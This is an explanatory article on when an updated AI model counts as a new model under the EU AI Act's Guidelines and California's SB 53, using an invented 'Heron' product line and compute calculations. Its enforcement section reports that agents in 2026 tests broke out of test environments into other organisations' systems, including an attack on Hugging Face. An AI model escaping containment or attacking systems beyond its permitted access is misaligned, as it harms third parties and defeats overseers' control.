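# When a model update counts as a new model under frontier AI regulation

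## How AI models are updated, and why the law must say what one model is

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. Developers usually change a model after releasing it. They train it further, shrink it or connect it to new tools, and sell the result under a new name or, often, the old one. But laws on the most capable models attach duties to "a model". Its developer has to notify a regulator about it, assess its risks and publish documents about it. Someone therefore has to decide when a changed model is still the same model and when it is a new one with its own duties. The European Union and California have both tried, and their answers differ in wording, threshold and legal force.

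### From one training run to a product line

Work on a model starts with the large pre-training run, the foundational training on a large amount of data that builds the model's general abilities. For a language model this mostly means predicting the next fragment of text. The model makes a guess, the training software compares the guess with the real text and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the guess better, and the cycle repeats over trillions of fragments. Developers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as one addition or one multiplication. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), "the Guidelines" from here on, offer a formula for estimating the total:

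C = N · L · H · U

Here N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is the peak number of operations each chip can perform per second, and U is the average share of that peak actually used.

Companies often do not disclose which of their products share a pre-training run, so the example here is an invented product line called Heron. In autumn 2025, its maker runs 20,000 chips for 60 days (about 5.2 million seconds). Each chip has a peak of 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40% utilisation. The formula gives about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

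The model that comes out of this run continues text well but is bad at following instructions. Post-training, meaning all the later training that starts from the pre-trained weights, turns it into a product. The company first fine-tunes the model on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. During post-training, engineers save copies of the weights, known as checkpoints. The company starts selling one checkpoint in February 2026 as Heron 5. In September it takes that checkpoint, trains it for some weeks more on programming tasks and sells the result as Heron 5.5, a point release. The version number is a marketing decision. The company could also have used the name Heron 5.5 for a model from a second pre-training run,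 or sold the updated weights as Heron 5 without announcing a change.

Other products come from the same run. Heron 5 Mini is made by distillation, in which engineers train a much smaller model on the large model's answers. The small model learns much of the large one's skill and costs far less to run. Quantisation stores each weight with less precision. Going from 16 bits to 4, for example, cuts the memory needed for the weights to a quarter, usually with some loss of quality. Weight merging combines two sets of weights arithmetically, for instance by averaging a version tuned for medicine with one tuned for law, and can produce a usable third version without further training. The European Commission names these three techniques in the Guidelines as reasons why it is hard to say where one model ends.

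Other updates leave the weights unchanged. A developer can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. It can add tools, such as a web browser or a command line. It can also lengthen the thinking time, the computation a model may use on a problem before it answers, and tighten or loosen the filters around the model. Suppose that in June 2026 Heron 5 gets a command line and permission to work on a task for hours. Its weights are the same as in February, but a user can now have it carry out a long job on a live computer system, which the February product could not do. For someone worried about cyberattacks, this may matter more than the change from Heron 5 to Heron 5.5.

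None of the obvious markers of a new model works on its own. Developers can rename a product that has hardly changed, or keep the old name for one that has. Checking for new weights would not catch the June update, and neither would measuring training compute, which both the EU and California use for their thresholds.

### The instruments and their force

The EU's AI Act is a binding law that entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025. These duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A provider can be based outside the EU. As a rough test, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

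The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is a systemic-risk model, the most regulated class. Heron 5, at 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, is about four times the threshold. A provider may contest the presumption by arguing that its model does not match the most advanced ones, but citing its safeguards does not help, and the duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic-risk model.

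In the Guidelines, the European Commission asks providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, and to keep tracking the total after release. A model released at 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP can therefore cross the 10^25 threshold through later training. Calling the later version a new model would not reset the total, because the compute behind any weights it inherits also counts. Compute is also added together when models are merged, so two models from separate runs of 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP each make a merged model of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If a company uses a model to generate private training data, the compute for all the samples counts, including those it discards. Compute used for evaluations and failed experiments does not count.

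Distillation differs in that the compute used to train the parent model isn't counted, though the compute used to generate the parent's answers is if the company keeps those answers private. If Heron 5 Mini is treated as a separate model, its counted compute could therefore be well under 10^25 FLOP while it has much of the ability of a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

The Guidelines, which the European Commission published on 18 July 2025, do not bind providers. The Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority. It says it will base its own enforcement on the Guidelines but still look at each case separately. It may also amend or withdraw them. The Commission counts whatever a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model. This is the Commission's interpretation, and a court could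 reject it, but until one does, a provider who ignores it takes a considerable risk.

The Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 ("the Code") is voluntary. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for systemic-risk models. Under it, signatories submit a Model Report before release and update it as risks change. The report sets out their risk assessment and safeguards (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

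If a provider signs the Code, the European Commission will concentrate on whether the provider keeps to it, and may count the provider's efforts in its favour when setting a fine. Signing does not bring a "presumption of conformity", which would mean that regulators took adherence as proof of compliance. The Commission's Guidelines reserve that presumption for harmonised standards, which are to replace the Code later, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) gives the same reading. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore overstates the benefit when it writes that the Code offers the presumption. A provider that does not sign has to show by other means how it complies, for example with an analysis of the gaps between its own measures and the Code's. It should also expect more requests for information, and the Commission specifically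 mentions questions about modifications to its models.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, according to an October 2026 report in the Italian outlet Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. In July 2025, CSET reported that Meta had refused to sign. It listed Google and Mistral AI as supporters alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, but that doesn't establish that Google and Mistral AI signed.

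California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is also binding and has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier models", which are those trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Heron 5 would need about two and a half times its compute to reach that threshold, so its maker could have to complete a full risk assessment under EU law but have no duties under SB 53. According to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), frontier model developers must publish a transparency report at or before the deployment of each new or "substantially modified" frontier model. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish a safety framework, which sets out their own rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. They must review it every year and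 update it within 30 days of a material change.

### What depends on the count

Take the four Heron products of 2026 (5, 5.5, Mini and a quantised edition) and ask how many models they are.

A provider's first duty is to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the 10^25 threshold, or of it becoming known that the model will. Companies allocate chips long before they train, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run begins. Heron's maker would have notified in the autumn of 2025, months before it had a model to sell. That notification covers Heron 5.5 if it is the same model. Otherwise the company must notify again, because 5.5 inherits all of its predecessor's compute and so also meets the threshold.

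The paperwork scales in the same way. Providers must draw up technical documentation for each model, keep it current, and publish a summary of the model's training content, though a single copyright policy can cover all their models. If four versions count as one model, the provider keeps a single growing file, which could in principle contain everything that four separate files would. In practice, a new file must be ready before the model can lawfully go on sale, whereas the provider has more say over when to update an existing one.

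The difference is greater for risk assessment. The Act requires a provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks continuously for each model, and the European Commission accepts a combination of ongoing checks and more thorough ones at intervals and before key decisions. According to CSET, a provider runs the Code's full process before releasing a new model or significantly updating an existing one. If all four Herons are one model, the question is whether 5.5 is a significant update, not whether it is a new model, and the provider is the first to judge that. The latest assessment in September may then still be the one from February, even though customers are using a different version.

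Compliance deadlines also depend on whether an update counts as a new model. Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a provider would gain time if its 2026 release counted as a continuation of a 2024 model.

Providers do not always gain when several products count as one model. Heron 5 Mini might fall outside the systemic-risk class if it were a separate model, but as part of Heron 5 it shares the parent's classification and all the duties that go with it. The Commission also has the power to have a model recalled from the market, and if the four products are one model, a recall of "the model" could on its face take all four off sale, including those that caused no trouble.

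The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so the number of updates that need their own transparency report plausibly affects how much a provider could owe in total. Even several such penalties would be small compared with the European maximum.

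### Enforcement up to December 2026

For the first year, the EU duties applied without sanctions. In the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises providers, promised to treat signatories who had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. The sanction-free period ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the powers to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and impose fines, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

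The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, later told journalists in Lisbon that the requests covered how companies use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor a model once it is on the market.

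Incidents during tests over the summer then pushed the Commission further. AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) had broken out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. In the best-known case, more than 700 agents running on two OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models. By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such incidents, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies more questions about how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. In ECO's Portuguese report of the Lisbon meeting, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen says that the Commission had received incident reports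 from the companies but had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that requests for information always come first and that opening investigations remained possible, which suggests that the "investigation" in the October headlines consisted of such requests. Press reports up to early December 2026 show no fine or formal proceeding against a model provider.

The incidents have also opened a legal dispute that may be decided by whether a test version counts as a separate model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and some lawyers conclude that the Act does not apply to a model still under test. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico largely agreed, but said the Act does apply once such a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with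 Hugging Face. Neither position settles how to treat a test version derived from a product already on sale. The lawyers' argument is strongest if that version is a new model. It is much harder to say that the Act does not yet apply if the version is a later stage of a model that customers have been using for months, because that model is already on the market.

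## The European Commission's rule: one pre-training run, one model

Three paragraphs of the Guidelines set out the EU's test for whether a company that updates its own model has created a new one. Paragraph 22 explains why the European Commission needs this test. Under Recitals 114 and 115 of the AI Act (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs that precede a law's articles), providers of systemic-risk models should manage risk and guard against cyberattacks throughout a model's lifecycle, so the Commission has to define when that lifecycle begins and what it includes.

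Under paragraph 23, a model's lifecycle begins when the large pre-training run starts. Smaller experimental runs before that do not count. Anything the provider then does to the model belongs to the same lifecycle, "rather than giving rise to new models". This includes work done before or after the model goes on sale, and work a contractor does on the provider's behalf. Heron 5, the invented model with a pre-training run of 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, is therefore the same model as its point release Heron 5.5 and as the Heron 5 that was given a command line in June.

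The Commission reads "model" broadly because techniques such as distillation and merging blur the line between one model and the next. But in paragraph 23 it cites no article or recital for its conclusion that a provider's own fine-tuning never makes a new model. Recital 97 of the Act supports the opposite conclusion, that general-purpose models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models". The Commission quotes that sentence only in paragraph 60, where it discusses modifications by other companies.

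Paragraph 24 ties the provider's duties to this lifecycle. The documentation has to stay current, and the copyright policy and the work on systemic risk have to continue, for as long as it lasts. For the summary of training content, the Commission left it to a template from the AI Office to specify when later training requires an update. A provider may develop some governance measures against systemic risk once and apply them to all its models. The Commission expects more thorough risk assessment "before key decisions", and the release of an updated version is presumably one, but it does not say so in paragraph 24. (Anyone looking these paragraphs up should know that the annex's internal cross-references are slightly off. In paragraph 63, for example, the Commission refers readers to paragraph 115 for the meaning of "training compute", which it explains in paragraph 118.)

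### The draft of April 2025

The Commission initially considered a different rule. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, open for comment from 22 April to 22 May 2025, set out two ways a provider could turn its own model into a new one. Another large pre-training run would always produce a "distinct model". A modification would also produce one if it used enough compute, and otherwise would produce only a "model version".

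The draft set the compute cutoff for treating a modification as a distinct model at a third of the compute at which the relevant duties begin. The draft threshold for general-purpose models was 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the final figure, so a modification that used about 3 × 10^21 FLOP created a distinct model for the documentation, copyright and training-summary duties. For the systemic-risk duties, the modification also had to change systemic risk significantly, which the AI Office presumed it did above about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

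Suppose Heron's maker trained Heron 5.5 on 4,000 of its chips for 30 days. That is a tenth of the pre-training run's chip time and, at the same utilisation, about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the draft, Heron 5.5 would have been a distinct model for both documentation and systemic risk, so it would have needed its own documentation and its own risk assessment. With a tenth of that compute, it would still have been a distinct model for documentation but only a version of Heron 5 for systemic risk.

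As models grew, the fixed thresholds would also have counted more updates as new models. For a model pre-trained with 10^27 FLOP, a third of 10^25 FLOP is about 0.3% of the original compute, so almost any serious update would have made a new model. That may be why the Commission dropped the idea, though the only reason it gave was the difficulty of telling models apart. The AI Office had warned in the draft that this part was "especially likely to change".

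The AI Office's proposed rule changed completely in the final text. According to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two texts, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a provider's own later development is "never a new model", and the compute threshold for new models applies only to other companies. The final text also omits some useful details. The AI Office had proposed that a provider update its documentation whenever it made a different version available. It had also acknowledged that a new version might need a new risk assessment, and expected the Code to specify when. The sentence that another large pre-training run makes a distinct model is also gone, so this now follows only by implication.

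The Commission's rule of July 2025 is most likely still in place, though the evidence for the autumn of 2026 is thinner. In paragraph 116, the Commission promised to review the Guidelines when practical experience, market developments, enforcement or a court ruling made it necessary. It had apparently not revised them as of 1 May 2026, when the download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still gave the date as 18 July 2025 and mentioned no later edition. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law-firm update from the end of July, dates the Guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. This looks like a mistake, because the second date is exactly a year after the real one and the firm describes the same 10^23 threshold and compliance dates. The AI Office has since published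 answers to frequent questions, including some on modification by other companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Such answers do not amend the Guidelines.

### Which products share a model

The rule is easiest to apply to two products from one pre-training run. Suppose Heron's maker takes the pre-trained weights behind Heron 5 and separately trains them into a legal assistant. Both products were developed from the same run, so they are one model, even though neither was built from the other and customers can use both on the same day. The Commission writes of "different stages" of development, which suggests a single sequence, but real product ranges branch. The provider still has to assess each branch, because it can learn little about what Heron 5 can do by testing the legal assistant.

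Separately trained sizes come out the other way. If a company runs a large pre-training run for each of three sizes, it has three models, whatever name they share. Their duties can differ too. For many language models the European Commission accepts an estimate of compute from size and data:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of parameters (essentially the weights) and D is the number of tokens, the text fragments used in training. A small model in a family, with 8 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, comes to 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. That makes it a general-purpose model but is far below the systemic-risk threshold, even if the largest model in the family is well above it.

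Distilled models are harder to classify. In paragraph 23, the Commission lists distillation among the techniques through which a provider may develop "a model", which suggests that a distilled Heron 5 Mini is just further development of Heron 5. But a student model often starts from random weights and learns from a large body of text, some of it written by the parent, and this can look very much like a large pre-training run of its own. In paragraph 122, the Commission excludes the parent's training compute from the student's count "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". So it evidently thinks that parent and student can be either the same model or different ones, but it doesn't say how to tell which.

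A sensible dividing line would be whether a small model inherits weights from the large one. Engineers sometimes make a small model by deleting parts of the large one and retraining what is left on the large model's answers. The result keeps weights from the original run, so it is hard to describe as anything but a development of the large model. If the small model is instead trained from scratch, with foundational training on a large data set, the case for calling it a new model is much stronger. But this distinction is an inference from the definition of a large pre-training run, and a provider that relied on it would be taking a risk.

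Merged weights are unproblematic if both parents come from one run. If Heron's maker averages its medical and legal versions, the result stays inside the Heron 5 lifecycle. Weights from two separate runs are another matter, because the merged model would then be downstream of both, and nothing in paragraph 23 tells the provider whether it continues the first model, continues the second or starts a third. (Averaging weights from unrelated runs seldom works well, so this is mostly a theoretical worry for now.)

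The rule works least well for continued pre-training. Suppose that in 2027 the company trains Heron 5's weights on ten trillion new tokens of general text and sells the result as Heron 6. If Heron has 400 billion parameters, this uses another 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The training could count as a second large pre-training run because it uses a large amount of data and builds general abilities, which fits part of the Commission's definition. But the Commission also calls the large run "foundational", and Heron 6 builds on an existing model. Paragraph 23 covers "any subsequent development" by the provider, so the same-model reading seems closer to the text. On that reading, a company that never again starts from random weights could release any number of product generations over a decade, and all of them would count as one model. The Commission reserves the right to judge each case on its specifics,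 but it has set no upper limit on how much a provider can develop a model before it counts as new.

### Compute adds up across versions

The running total of a model's compute matters most near the threshold. Take a model that a provider releases after 8 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, a fifth below the systemic-risk threshold. Some months later the provider adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning:

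8 × 10^24 + 3 × 10^24 = 1.1 × 10^25

The update moves a model already on the market into the systemic-risk class. The two-week deadline for notifying the Commission could well start on the day the company reserves chips for the reinforcement learning, before that training begins. The company must report its estimate of the training compute to two significant figures and explain how it arrived at it. The systemic-risk duties begin when total training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, which here happens two thirds of the way through the added training. If the two versions count as one model, the duties presumably also cover the older version, although it was trained with only 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

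A provider may estimate these figures by any method that, in its best judgement, is accurate to within 30%. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 could therefore have a true figure of 1.17 × 10^25 and still have estimated acceptably. It must document its assumptions and the uncertainty.

In April 2025, the AI Office proposed that providers estimate only their pre-training compute in advance, because pre-training still made up "the vast majority" of the total for the most advanced models. In the final Guidelines, the Commission instead asks them to estimate the cumulative amount. The change matters for models trained with heavy reinforcement learning, which accounts for 27% of the total in the example.

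An update can also change a model's class by changing its abilities. A provider may have persuaded the European Commission that a model above the threshold does not match the most advanced ones. If the facts behind that decision change substantially, the Commission will require the provider to notify it again. A large jump in benchmark results after an update would plausibly count as such a change.

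The Guidelines leave open how to count compute when a model branches. Suppose the provider starts from the same 8 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and adds 1.5 × 10^24 to make a chatbot and another 1.5 × 10^24 to make a programming tool. Each set of weights took 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but if the two products are one model, its total could be 1.1 × 10^25. Counting each branch separately makes more technical sense, because the Commission asks providers to count the compute that contributed to "the model's capabilities", and the chatbot's training contributed nothing to the programming tool. However, applied literally, the one-model rule suggests using the combined total.

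The Commission's count may also go further than the Act allows. Under recital 111, cumulative compute includes the compute used to enhance a model's capabilities "prior to deployment". The provider in the first example could argue that its model has never crossed the threshold, because it deployed the model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP and did the reinforcement learning afterwards. The Commission quotes the recital in paragraph 119 but does not discuss the phrase "prior to deployment".

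It has decent answers. Article 51(2), which creates the presumption, refers to the compute used for the model's training and contains no cut-off at deployment. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it. The recital also says that cumulative compute "includes" the listed activities, so the list need not be complete. If counting stopped at the first release, a company could release early at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and do the rest of its training afterwards.

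The Commission can hardly argue that the updated version was not yet on the market during the reinforcement learning, and that all its compute therefore came before its own deployment. This argument requires the updated version to count as something separate, with its own deployment, which paragraph 23 rules out. Under that paragraph there is one model, and customers have been using it for months. The Commission would probably still win in court on the wording of the article, but providers can base their best argument on the Commission's own definition of a model.

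The Commission does not count compute used for evaluations, failed experiments, training reward models (which grade attempts in reinforcement learning), recomputing intermediate results to save memory, or generating publicly accessible synthetic data. It may change this list as technology develops. The most important exclusion is the training of the parent model in distillation, at least where the student is a separate model. If the student is the same model as its parent, the parent's pre-training is part of the student's lifecycle and therefore counts.

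How much this exclusion matters depends on how the student model is trained. Suppose Heron 5 Mini has 20 billion parameters and is trained on ten trillion tokens, one trillion of them generated by Heron 5. By the formula above, Mini's own training takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, a third of what training takes, so generating Heron 5's tokens adds another 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The total is 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold.

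But if the company keeps only one in ten of Heron 5's answers, it has to count all ten trillion generated tokens. Generating them takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which brings Mini's total to 9.2 × 10^24, just short of the threshold. The company could reduce the total to 1.2 × 10^24 by publishing the data. The Commission leaves out public synthetic data because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public text, but a company that generated the data itself should be able to identify it.

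### When another company makes the change

Paragraphs 60 to 71 cover companies that modify someone else's model, such as a start-up that downloads published weights and trains them further. In these cases the Commission accepts that a modification can produce a new model with a new provider, but only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

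The threshold is relative because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute on a larger model. Companies that modify large models would therefore reach a fixed threshold with less data than companies that modify small ones. The AI Office had proposed fixed thresholds in April 2025, the same ones as for a provider's own changes. The European Commission now says in its FAQ that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", and in paragraph 67 it acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion. It expects more to do so as companies use more compute to modify models.

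If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute went into the original model, the Commission replaces the threshold with a third of the compute at which the original's class begins. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and about 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. These fallbacks can be much stricter than the main test. A third of Heron 5's compute is about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but if Heron's maker keeps its figures secret and outsiders cannot estimate them, a modifier becomes a provider at roughly a quarter of that amount.

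A modifier above the threshold must document only its own modification, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it used. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified one is too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full set of risk duties.

It can also be unclear who made a change. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service. The customer supplies the examples and pays, but the weights stay on the developer's computers. The Commission says in a footnote that control over the weights may be an important factor in such cases. This suggests much of this fine-tuning counts as the developer's own modification, which would make the resulting copies part of the original model's lifecycle.

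DeepSeek's models give an idea of how high a third is. The Chinese company released V3 in December 2024 and, a month later, R1, a reasoning model that it trained from V3's base weights. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek put the full training at about 2.79 million hours on H800 chips. In its paper on R1, published in *Nature* in September 2025, it gave about 147,000 hours on the same type of chip for the later work:

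147,000 / 2,790,000 ≈ 5.3%

The 147,000 hours include about 101,000 for R1-Zero, an experimental model that helped to produce R1's training data. R1's own training took about 41,000 hours, or 1.5% of V3's. Hours are a proxy for operations. The chips probably did fewer operations per hour during reinforcement learning, when much of the time goes into generating attempts, so the true shares of V3's compute may be even lower. Since DeepSeek made both models, R1 is a later stage of V3 under the lifecycle rule. Another company building R1 from V3 would have had to use about 930,000 hours, more than six times the 147,000, to count as a provider.

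DeepSeek nevertheless reported a large improvement from V3 to R1, from about 39% to about 80% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. A modification can evidently double a model's score on a hard test with a small fraction of the compute that the Commission treats as a sign of significant change. The Commission itself calls training compute an imperfect proxy for capabilities.

The thresholds also give different results for R1. V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. R1's share, at 5.3%, would be at most about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about 50 times the amount that would have made R1 a distinct model for documentation purposes under the April 2025 draft. It is also about five times the fallback threshold for an outside modifier, which would apply if DeepSeek had kept V3's size and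 training hours secret and nobody could estimate them. So whether such a modifier becomes a provider can depend on what the original developer chose to publish.

### Whether it should matter who makes the change

The same training can have quite different legal effects depending on who does it:

| Original model (FLOP) | Added training (FLOP) | If the original provider does it | If another company does it |
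|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | Same model, now in the systemic-risk class | 31% of the original, so normally not a provider |
| 8 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | Same model, now in the systemic-risk class | 37.5%, so provider of a new systemic-risk model |
| 4.1 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^24 | Same model | 10%, so normally not a provider |
| 4.1 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 | Same model | 37%, so provider of a new systemic-risk model |

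Part of the difference is easy to defend. The original provider already has duties for the model and keeps them whatever it does next. An outsider has none until it counts as a provider, so the threshold determines whether anyone new becomes responsible. Treating each large update by the original provider as a new model would require another notification and another file, but the same company would be responsible. In paragraph 65, the European Commission relies on a related point, that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a very large outside modification will change systemic risk. This reasoning hardly applies to the provider's own training runs.

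This seems to imply that the original provider can be expected to foresee changes that others make using less than a third of the original training compute, which is a demanding standard. If a developer publishes the weights of a systemic-risk model, anyone can give the model the kind of training that turned V3 into R1, and by this logic the developer's risk assessment should have anticipated the result.

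The first row of the table is worse, because there may be no risk assessment at all. The original provider doesn't have to do one because its model is below the systemic-risk threshold, and the modifier normally doesn't either because it used less than a third of the original's compute. Yet their combined compute is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold of 10^25. This can happen with any original model between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The AI Office saw this problem in April 2025 and proposed that a modifier take on the systemic-risk duties whenever the combined compute passed 10^25 and the modifier knew, or should have known, the original figure. The Commission left that condition out of the final section on modifiers. The Commission can still argue that the change was significant despite the low percentage, or designate the model individually, but it would have to notice the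 model first.

The case for treating providers differently is weaker for the timing of reassessment. The Commission chose a third mainly because it expects a model modified with that much compute to change significantly. That expectation doesn't depend on who pays for the training. If it is true of a start-up that adds 37% to Heron 5's compute, it is also true of Heron's maker, which might even get more out of the same compute because it knows the model better. Yet the start-up has to notify the Commission and take on the full risk duties for a new model, while Heron's maker reaches no fixed point at which it has to start again. Heron's maker does have a continuous duty to assess risk, which the Code makes more specific for signatories through its rules on updating a Model Report. The Commission could have kept the one-model rule and still required a full reassessment after a given amount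 of added compute. That requirement would miss consequential changes that take less compute, such as R1. Proposals to measure change by a model's behaviour are attractive mainly because they could catch such changes.

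## Versions of models that were on the EU market before August 2025

The lifecycle rule also affects how long a provider has to comply. Article 111(3) of the AI Act sets a later deadline of 2 August 2027 for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. In paragraph 109 of the Guidelines, the European Commission quotes this provision and adds that it "covers such models throughout their entire lifecycle".

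The extra time can therefore extend to products that did not exist in August 2025. Suppose Heron's maker pre-trained an earlier model, Heron 4, in 2024 with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and began selling it in the EU in March 2025. A year later it trained Heron 4's weights further and released the result as Heron 4.5. Under paragraph 23, Heron 4.5 is a later stage of Heron 4. Heron 4 was on the market before the cut-off, so the company has until August 2027 to comply for both, including with the systemic-risk duties. Heron 5, on sale since February 2026, comes from a new pre-training run and had to comply from the start. In spring 2026 both Heron 4.5 and Heron 5 would be on sale, but the Act would require a risk assessment only for Heron 5.

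Paragraph 109 can be read more narrowly. The Commission may only mean that compliance must eventually cover every stage of an older model, including training from years before. But this reading makes little difference as long as paragraph 23 stands. If Heron 4.5 is the same model as Heron 4, it was on the market in time and Article 111(3) applies to it directly.

Whether a model gets extra time to comply depends on when it was first supplied in the EU, not when it was trained. A model that finished pre-training in June 2025 but first went on sale on 7 August gets no extra time, and neither does one that was available only in the United States before the cut-off. A free preview for European customers might be enough, because the Act's definition covers supply in the course of a commercial activity whether or not anyone pays. In its FAQ, the European Commission also treats a model as on the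 market if the provider uses it for internal processes that are essential to a service for others. The Commission presumably meant this to stop companies from avoiding their duties, but it could also help a provider claim an earlier date. A company that was already running part of its customer service on an unreleased model in July 2025 could argue that the 2027 deadline applies.

The extra time has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers of newer models. Providers of older models also get some relief that continues after the deadline. Under paragraph 111 of the Guidelines, they do not have to retrain a model or make it unlearn data where this is impossible for actions already taken, where information about the training data is missing, or where retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify such cases, and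 the Commission expects them to do so in the published training summary. Heron's maker could plausibly use this relief for data it collected in 2023, but it could not plausibly claim that information is missing about the data it used to train Heron 4.5 in 2026.

Other companies do not get the extra time. Suppose a start-up adds 8 × 10^24 FLOP of training to Heron 4 in January 2026. That is 40% of the original compute, above the one-third threshold at which the Commission treats a modifier as a provider, so all the systemic-risk duties apply to the start-up immediately. Heron's maker could do the same training on the same day and have until August 2027. The law firm Clifford Chance reached a similar conclusion soon after the Guidelines came out. Its *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025) concludes that outsiders who significantly change an older model are probably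 bound immediately, while the Guidelines "lend weight" to the argument that the original provider keeps its extra time unless it carries out a new large pre-training run. It also warns that the Act itself does not clearly settle the point.

### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. If it had done so six days earlier, it would have had until 2027 to comply, however the model was trained. Because it released the model later, the deadline depends on whether GPT-5 came from a new pre-training run. If it did, OpenAI had to publish a training summary at release. Assuming that training took more than 10^25 FLOP, OpenAI also had to notify the Commission by 16 August, because paragraph 115 set a two-week limit for models that were already trained or in training when the duties began. If OpenAI instead built GPT-5 on the pre-trained weights of a model it was already selling in Europe, such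 as GPT-4o from 2024, it has until 2027 under the Commission's reading.

The press treated GPT-5 as new. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its new generative AI model* is typical, but the headline reflects how OpenAI presented the product and is not evidence about its weights. Open Future, a European think tank, made the legal claim in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025). It counts the GPT-5 family among the models released since the duties began and criticises OpenAI for publishing only a very brief description of the training data. That conclusion is right if GPT-5 came from a new training run, but the release date alone does not establish that it did.

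The Commission's position is known only secondhand. According to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*, published before enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission was willing to impose fines but was still assessing whether newer models had immediate obligations. This suggests that it did not think a model's release date was enough to settle the question.

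OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) states that this successor to GPT-5 "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". OpenAI says the same of two later models in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Each summary also applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so OpenAI has adopted the Commission's vocabulary.

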